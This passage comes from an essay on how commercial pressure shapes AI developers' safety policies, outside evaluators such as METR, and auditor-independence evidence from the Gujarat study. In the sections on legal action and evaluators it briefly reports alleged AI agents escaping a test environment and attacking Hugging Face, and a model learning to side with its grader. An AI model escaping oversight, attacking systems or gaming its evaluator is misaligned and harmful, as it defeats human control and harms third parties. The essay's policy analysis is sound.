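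In April Anthropic clarified the threshold, which it had described as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers had pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic said it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities and that the clarification did not significantly change the policy. Doubling that rate is probably harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power, and a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

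Anthropic nevertheless told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. By Anthropic's own assessment, its latest released model had not crossed the threshold, so the company could have waited. This counts against the suspicion that it redefined the threshold to avoid meeting it. But the admission had milder consequences than it would have had in 2025, when the promise to pause was still in force.

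Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy in under three years. The smaller changes went in both directions.

| Date | Earlier rule | Later rule | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments every three months | Every six months, or after a fourfold rise in effective computing power | Teams were putting frequency ahead of quality | Looser |
| October 2024 | Stronger safeguards for a model that can copy itself and survive on its own | More tests for such a model while the company prepares safeguards | The ability, at the level first chosen, doesn't require the stronger standard | Looser |
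| October 2024 | No threshold for speeding up AI research | A new threshold | Fast progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risks | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state | "Minor revision" | Looser |
| April 2026 | The company picks outside reviewers after consulting the trust | The trust must approve the choice and can request a review | None in its public log | Tighter |

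Anthropic explained the longer interval partly by admitting that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It said the extra days had produced better tests and that the lapse posed minimal risk. That may well be true, but the company responded to a missed deadline by doubling the time allowed. The change to the security standard is harder to dismiss as routine, because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

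### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework "a living document" for tracking catastrophic risks and protecting against them. Under that version, OpenAI could release only models whose risk it rated medium or lower after adding safeguards. In April 2025 the company rewrote the framework, adding that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

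OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's later change, since a rival has to release a dangerous model before OpenAI can use the clause. But the third condition, on overall risk, becomes easier to meet as the situation gets worse, because a second dangerous model may seem to add little risk once the first is available to everybody.

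OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. The old version had a threshold for a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), testing whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy went from mandatory to voluntary. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society would have to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI.

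The sycophantic GPT-4o update came out in the same month. The old persuasion tests would probably not have caught it, because they measured a model's ability to change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic model agrees with what people already think.

The revision tightened one requirement by adding reports on how well safeguards work to the existing reports on what models can do. It kept the basic design, in which dangerous abilities trigger specified responses. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the new text, concluded that the new version "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI has since written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by the European Union's AI Act, but still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that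 go beyond what the law requires.

### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind has mostly expanded its safety policy. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2024) set thresholds for dangerous abilities in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025 it added measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. That September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its oversight of models used internally, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, so two companies facing much the same competition reached nearly opposite conclusions about similar risks.

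Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework has a lower set of thresholds, which prompt an assessment once a risk is significant but not yet critical. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explained that it also raises the security standard for models that people could misuse, with new measures against insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups. Anthropic had narrowed its duty to guard against insiders a year earlier, although the two standards are not directly comparable.

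Google can pay for its AI research from its other businesses, so its example fits the theory that dependence on outside money weakens safety commitments. But one company is weak evidence, and a stricter policy constrains a company little until a model reaches one of the policy's thresholds. It was also Anthropic, not Google, that withdrew a promise, although Anthropic has a legal duty to consider a public benefit and Google's parent is an ordinary corporation.

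### Shorter testing and missing computers

A developer can do less safety work without changing the wording of its policy. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with the six months testers had for GPT-4. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised framework shortly after such reports. The framework combines automated tests with deeper reviews, and the automation could explain some of the reduction in testing time.

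The number of days spent on testing measures effort rather than safety, so the reports would be more informative if someone compared how many problems testers found under the short and long schedules. Who chooses the schedule is a greater worry. If product managers announce a launch date before testing begins, the testers face the same kind of pressure as the FDA's reviewers near a deadline.

OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team is easier to check because it included a number. In July 2023 the company set up the team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to getting that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused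 its requests for more computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

OpenAI's promise did not say how much computing power the team would get each year, so the company could have planned to supply most of it later. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, which made that defence hard to test. The people who described the refusals had no obvious reason to invent them, though some may have been disappointed colleagues.

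Resignations are weaker evidence on their own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some of them argued that it had pushed the industry closer to using AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety concerns, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. These researchers disagree with Anthropic's strategy, but they could do so without having seen investors or customers influence it.

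### Why neither of two developers stops alone

A numerical example can illustrate Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise. Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, each have a new model and must choose between testing its safety for six months and releasing it immediately. The invented scores below combine everything the companies care about, including their income, their survival and the risk to the public.

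| | Beta tests | Beta rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha tests** | Alpha 8, Beta 8 | Alpha 1, Beta 10 |
| **Alpha rushes** | Alpha 10, Beta 1 | Alpha 4, Beta 4 |

Alpha does better by rushing whether Beta tests (10 instead of 8) or rushes (4 instead of 1). The same is true for Beta, so both rush and score 4, although each would have scored 8 if both had tested. Promising each other to test would not help, because each would gain by breaking its promise. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

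Now suppose both companies worry more about the public, so that rushing ahead of a cautious rival is worth only 6. Testing is then the better choice for Alpha as long as it is confident enough that Beta will test too. If p is the probability that Beta tests, Alpha can expect

8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p from testing, and

6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p from rushing.

Testing is better when p is above 0.6. When p is 0.5, Alpha rushes even though it would prefer that both test, and Beta may be making the same calculation.

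Anthropic's new policy makes the most sense in this second situation, because a company there would willingly keep a promise to match its rivals' caution if it could see what they were doing. A company in the first situation would have no reason to keep that promise.

Thompson gives a similar explanation for why politicians keep raising campaign money. A member of Congress may hate asking donors for money, but if she stops and her opponent doesn't, she will probably lose her seat and the system will continue without her. Thompson thinks this pressure helps explain how institutional corruption survives, so a company under the same kind of pressure may still be corrupt.

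Unlike AI developers, however, members of Congress belong to a single institution with a purpose, and it can pass a law that binds them all. The AI industry has no shared purpose or common procedure, and Anthropic's board can't bind OpenAI's, which is one reason Dario Amodei has asked lawmakers to limit the pace of development. Donors also get access in return for their money, whereas a rival gives Anthropic nothing and gets no access. The pressure on Anthropic comes from investors and customers who might take their money to the rival.

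The numbers in the table also depend on the assumption that being cautious alone is nearly ruinous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that caution also brings benefits. He accepted that a race to the bottom is "very real" but described a "Race to the Top" that works against it, in which responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and rivals copy them to compete. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If such benefits raised the score for testing alone from 1 to 5 in the second example, Alpha would do better by testing whatever Beta did.

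Amodei's evidence is his own recollections, and he has an interest in thinking well of his strategy. But Anthropic gave him a better example on 30 November, when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Roberto Tallarita had warned that investors might punish such a delay, but the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

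One morning's trading can't show that investors like caution. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and investors who feared a long delay may simply have been relieved that it was short. The trading does suggest that Anthropic can afford a six-week delay. Amodei also wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which gives a rough idea of how cautious it is willing to be when other developers don't have to wait.

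### Revision, corrosion or corruption

A company that revises a policy because it has learned something should be able to give a reason that would also apply if it had no competitors. Anthropic's longer testing interval meets this standard, because rushing makes a test worse whether or not a company has competitors. OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion also meets it, although Google DeepMind's decision suggests that the opposite conclusion was at least as reasonable. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause does not meet the standard, because the company attributes the change to competition.

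That doesn't make the withdrawal corrupt. If pausing alone would let careless developers shape the future, then keeping the promise would have harmed the public that Anthropic exists to benefit. Neither Thompson nor Lessig treats an honest mistake as corruption, and the withdrawal may not even be a mistake. But the argument is also very convenient for Anthropic, because it lets the company keep selling better models, and its leaders own shares worth billions. Moore and colleagues describe auditors who came to believe what their clients wanted them to believe without noticing any pressure, and Anthropic's leaders could do the same.

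Thompson's test concerns the conditions in which they decide, not their sincerity. The first part is easy to meet, because revenue is an institutional gain that Anthropic needs. The second is that investors or customers obtained a privileged hearing on the policy, and there is no public evidence that they did. The third is a tendency to subvert procedures. The new policy has a weakness here, because Anthropic can justify its own risks more easily the worse other developers behave. But it has to explain this reasoning in public and persuade both the board and the trust, which is some protection. On the present evidence, the change doesn't meet Thompson's test. It would come closer if the approvals turned out to be automatic.

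The weakening does not meet Lessig's definition either, but for a different reason. Competition is lawful and constant, and it may well have diverted Anthropic from its purpose. But rivals release models to win customers, not to weaken Anthropic's safety policy, so their influence is not strategic in his sense. If an investor made funding conditional on Anthropic dropping the promise, that influence would be strategic.

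Warren would ask whether Anthropic pretended to follow a rule it was breaking. Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons, which is the opposite of duplicity. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still think the company broke its word, and some concluded that developers' safety commitments are worthless. To find corruption, Warren would need evidence that Anthropic's leaders kept using the promise to win the trust of recruits, customers or governments after deciding to drop it.

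Miller's category of corrosion doesn't fit the change, because it was a deliberate decision and the people who made it could foresee its effect. It is less clear whether they could have avoided contributing to the harm. One developer may be unable to escape the trap alone, but several could escape it together, and Miller holds people responsible for failing to act jointly when they could. Amodei's campaign for binding rules is an attempt to make joint action possible. Newhouse would ask whether Anthropic held the promise on someone else's behalf. It probably did not, because it had always described the policy as voluntary and open to revision.

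OpenAI's treatment of the superalignment team is a stronger case under several of these tests. The company made a specific public promise, and Fortune's sources said leaders refused the team's requests for chips, so no external rival had to force the decision. If those chips went to products instead, OpenAI let its need for revenue override a commitment meant to protect safety research from that need. Thompson would ask whether product teams had a hearing that safety researchers lacked. Miller could find people who foresaw the result and were able to prevent it. If OpenAI kept advertising the 20% after deciding not to provide it, that would also meet Warren's condition.

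The available evidence does not show the reason for each refusal. Leaders may have thought that the team's experiments did not need so many chips, which would make this a broken promise based on a scientific judgement. Or perhaps dozens of managers each gave a little computing power to something more urgent, which would look more like corrosion, at least while nobody knew the total. Records of who asked for chips, who got them and why would distinguish these possibilities better than Leike's resignation can.

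Shorter testing falls between the two cases. OpenAI revised its methods if it automated the same checks, but it was caught in the trap if it cut them because a competitor was about to release a model. The shorter testing would meet Thompson's test if commercial launch dates regularly prevented testers from finishing work that OpenAI's own procedure required. Companies' amoral drift towards profit could produce any of these reports, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is true.

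### Where the law may already reach

Some of this conduct may have been unlawful. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The case concerns an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

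In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The office says OpenAI's public assurances that it closely monitored such tests were misleading, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. The office also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation.

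No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that it has improved safety since the summer, according to the Wall Street Journal report *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). The claim about OpenAI's culture comes close to an accusation of institutional corruption, but the state may be able to win without proving that claim. A court could find that OpenAI made misleading statements or endangered the public whether the cause was commercial pressure or poor engineering.

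The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an Axios report that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. The agency can use these documents to compare what the companies advertised with what they did.

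OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios reported that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

Deception claims of this kind apply to a company that breaks a safety promise while still advertising it, but much less to one that openly withdraws the promise first, as Anthropic did in February. Developers that fear such claims therefore have a reason to promise less, unless a statute sets a minimum they can't change. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they write most of it themselves.

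## Disclosure, outside evaluators and who pays them

A safety framework that a developer writes for itself protects the public only if someone outside the company can tell when the company breaks it. The easiest way to help outsiders is to disclose conflicts of interest and leave outsiders to take them into account. Doctors, researchers and financial advisers have disclosed conflicts for decades, and psychologists have tested how well disclosure works.

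### Readers who learn who paid

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published a randomised study in which doctors read summaries of drug trials. The 27 versions of the summaries differed in how rigorous the trial was and what they disclosed about its funding, among other things. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard reported that doctors were less willing to believe and act on a result if industry had funded the trial, even when it was large and well designed. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding.

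A doctor can reasonably trust industry-sponsored studies somewhat less, given the bias that Cochrane found in them. But she can't tell from a sponsor's name how much less to trust a particular trial. If she discounts all of a company's trials equally, she will trust the biased ones too much and the sound ones too little.

Other doctors barely reacted to disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real industry-funded trials. A third of the doctors saw nothing about money, a third saw the funder's name, and a third saw both the funder's name and the researchers' financial ties. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the conclusions differed by at most 0.6 points between groups, which could easily be chance. The trial was only large enough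 to find a big effect, so it may have missed a modest one.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that Dutch psychiatrists who read about a trial of an invented antipsychotic did not react to a funding disclosure either. Those who met drug company representatives or took industry money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that disclosure may be least effective for readers with industry ties, who most need it.

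### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Disclosure also affects the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that it can make advice worse. In the experiment, as described in *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), people guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for an accurate guess. Advisers with better information suggested a figure, but some of them earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure therefore raised the advisers' earnings and lowered those of the people it was meant to protect.

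Loewenstein and colleagues give two reasons why an adviser might exaggerate more. She may inflate her figure because she expects the listener to mark it down. She may also feel less obliged to be careful because she has given fair warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person being advised. In another experiment, advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Among people advised to choose it, 52% did so when they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. They trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but refusing it would have felt like calling the adviser dishonest. They were less likely to follow the advice if they heard about the conflict from someone else or could decide in private.

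These advisers could not avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) compared that situation with one in which advisers could refuse it. The task was to advise someone on how many dots in a grid were filled. When advisers could not refuse the conflict, 67% gave biased advice if they had to disclose it, against 33% if they didn't. When they could refuse it, 63% accepted it if it would stay hidden, but 33% did if they would have to disclose it. As a result, disclosure cut the average overstatement from 62 dots to 8, in a grid with 455 filled.

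Advising strangers about dots for a few dollars is very different from auditing a company. Cain and Banker (2020) warn that experiments in which disclosure works often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Much bias in medicine is unintentional, and Moore and colleagues argued that the same is true in auditing. A reader cannot easily correct for a bias that the adviser hasn't noticed.

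The distinction between avoidable and unavoidable conflicts is still useful for AI developers. A developer can't avoid needing revenue, so telling investors about that pressure, as Anthropic did in its long list of risks, probably won't change how the company responds. But a developer can choose whether to show advertisements beside advice or hire an evaluator who owns its shares, and having to disclose such choices gives it a reason to make better ones.

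### Transparency over a longer period

Lessig and Thompson both doubt that transparency is enough, and Thompson notes that by itself it may even be counterproductive. Their theories help explain why. Disclosure reveals that a member of Congress depends on her donors, but it doesn't give her another way to fund her next campaign. Voters who dislike her list of donors may also find that her opponent has a similar one.

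Thompson also cites more encouraging evidence from Olken and Pande's 2012 survey of research on corruption in developing countries. Anti-corruption reforms usually work at first and then fade, but transparency seems to help more over time. Politicians who expect disclosure perform better, and more talented people enter politics. In India, filing a freedom-of-information request could sometimes frighten officials into acting, whether or not they answered it.

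Most of this research concerns bribery and similar offences, and it assumes that voters can remove a politician. Thompson therefore argues that people must also be able to tell who is responsible. The public can't vote out a developer's board, but researchers can refuse to work for a company whose record they dislike. If disclosure influences where talented people work, its effect on AI developers may also take years to appear.

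### Changing who hires the auditor

A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own inspectors. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required highly polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, but some safeguards were already in place. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could ban dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

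Hardly anyone trusted the results. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

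1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor, so the factory could not withhold or bargain over the fee.
3. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit, whatever the auditor found.
4. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

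In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees per audit, but the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

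Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules about six months after the last audits, and it fell most at the dirtiest factories. Honest reports put these factories at the most risk, because the regulator could cut off the electricity of factories that far exceeded the limits. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been prepared to act on them.

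The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Without rechecks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report, and without random assignment, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. The result therefore supports the changes as a package but doesn't show that a central fund would work on its own.

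The result is also relevant to Moore and colleagues' theory that working for a client biases an auditor's judgement even without a bonus. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, and rules that deter fraud may do less to reduce unintentional bias. But random assignment also changes whom the auditor works for, which had the most influence in Moore's experiments.

Gujarat's regulator kept the idea in its revised scheme of January 2015, which includes random assignment, set fees and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie, which supported the study. India's national clean air programme later encouraged other states to adopt the scheme.

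### Assignment and blinding in other fields

In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. The United States had come close in May 2010, when the Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker. Under the amendment, a public board would have assigned a rating agency to each new complex debt security, so that the issuer could not shop for a high rating. In the final law, Congress replaced the amendment with a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up the assignment system.

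Opponents worried that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might take an official assignment as an endorsement. Gujarat addressed the first worry by rechecking the work and rewarding accuracy. This is harder with credit ratings, because a bad rating may stay hidden until the borrower defaults, whereas a pollution reading can be compared with another within days.

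A second team can quickly repeat a test of how often a model flatters users or helps someone build a weapon. An estimate that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe can't be checked this way. Rechecks would therefore help more with specific tests than with the overall risk assessments that matter most to release decisions.

Another approach is to blind evaluators to information that might bias them, as drug trials do. Thompson mentions this remedy, which Christopher Robertson and Aaron Kesselheim have explored in law, medicine and politics. The auditors in Moore's experiment could not have favoured the client if they hadn't known who had hired them, although in a real audit someone else would have to hire the auditors.

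Blinding is difficult for an evaluator who works in a developer's office. But the evaluator could send answers from several companies' models to separate graders without saying which company made which model. Some graders would still recognise a model's style, so the method would reduce bias but not eliminate it.

### METR at Anthropic

The most ambitious outside check on an AI developer so far is at Anthropic. In October, the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that it had begun giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't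 veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, with less access. For one section of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed in the review. An outside reviewer could therefore get a company to correct its public statements without having the power to stop a release.

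Employee-like access led to more serious criticism. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up research. Five days after METR published the estimate, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress, though the timing doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind.

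Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but the redactions also covered the subject on which METR had found Anthropic's own report inadequate.

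Redaction on this scale was new. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. As a safeguard, METR may disclose when Anthropic has used its right to redact and whether a finding depends on the missing material. In November METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which showed readers how far they still had to rely on METR's judgement.

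SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be a real check because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some developers' employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

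Gyges wrote this before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and METR's later criticism of the August report is good evidence that METR can contradict the company. The complaint about revocable access still applies. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and a government agency with legal powers backs them.

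Thompson's theory gives a reason to worry about evaluators' access even when developers don't pay them. METR has mostly relied on donations, and in earlier years it said it took no payment from developers for its evaluations. But an evaluator also needs access to models and staff, and the company under evaluation supplies it. That access is an institutional gain, so METR could become reluctant to offend Anthropic without taking its money. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever METR published, would reduce this danger.

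Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The trust has the power to approve outside reviewers, so management does not fully control the choice, but it is still made within Anthropic's own governance.

### Other evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm whose position is nearly the reverse of METR's. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, so Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic as a client.

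But Accenture earns its money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If a frightening report made its clients cautious, Accenture might lose consulting work worth far more than the evaluation. Audit firms had a similar problem when they sold consulting to the companies they audited. Judging an evaluator's independence therefore requires looking at its whole business, including income that doesn't come from the developer.

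Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that there is no settled system for funding them. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An independent team would also need a repeatable test to do a recheck like the one in Gujarat.

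*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements that OpenAI reached in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published after a model's release comes too late to affect the release. Apollo also does joint research with OpenAI, including the study of how o3 learned to side with its grader. Such research needs models that only OpenAI can supply.

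METR now works with both companies, so losing access to one would not force it to close. But the small number of evaluators makes it hard to copy Gujarat's random assignment of auditors, in which 42 firms took part in the first year. Choosing at random from four groups, each with its own speciality, would do little to prevent a developer from getting to know its evaluator.

Reuters reported this month that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

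Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues replaced in Gujarat. A developer that expects trouble could look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor that wants more clients could try to become known as lenient. The accord may still be better than having no auditor at all, particularly at companies that have never given outsiders access.

### The bills before Congress

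Congress could take some of these decisions away from developers. Three major proposals were circulating by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The law could then require developers to give evaluators access, and a developer could not end that access after an unwelcome report.

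The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would change who selects the evaluators more than the other two proposals would, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The other two differ mainly in what follows an evaluation. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so evaluators' findings would have direct consequences, as pollution readings had in Gujarat. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an evaluator could find a serious danger even if the developer had broken no federal safety rule.

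| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies equipment and space | Anthropic | METR, after any redactions by Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | No settled rule | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact and request delays |
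| Auditors under the accord | Each company | The company that hires them | The company | No settled rule |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | The government | The law | The government, within secrecy laws |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | The regulator sets up the evaluations | Depends on the final text | The law | Depends on the final text |

A regulator that required evaluations but let developers hire the evaluators would repeat Gujarat's first mistake. Congress could instead fund the regulator through mandatory fees on developers, like those drug companies pay to the FDA, but without setting deadlines like the FDA's.

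Government evaluators might also publish less than METR does. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authorisation, and an agency may prefer to settle a problem with a company quietly. A bill could address this by requiring a public summary of each evaluation that states how much it leaves out.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported, so no authority would have to vet them in advance. Licensing could shut out new evaluators when there are already too few, but without licences or random assignment, little would stop developers from choosing evaluators who tend to agree with them.

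### Researchers who rely on the industry

Regulators and evaluators both draw on academic research, much of which also depends on AI companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protected public health. They then created a council that gave independent scientists hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for work unrelated to the effects of smoking. In court, the companies later cited the universities they had supported as evidence of their social responsibility.

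The comparison rests partly on sponsorship. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on finance, whose organisers included the heads of AI at four big banks. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that Google had once dismissed a critic's research because a rival, Oracle, had funded the critic, which is the same argument that others now make about research Google funds.

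Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that technology companies meant to distort research. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits uncovered their internal documents, and no comparable record existed for AI. They also said they chose tobacco partly because it provokes a strong negative reaction, which makes the comparison vivid but doesn't make it fair. Much research on AI safety helps the companies' critics, and unlike cigarettes, AI has many uses that nobody wants to discourage.

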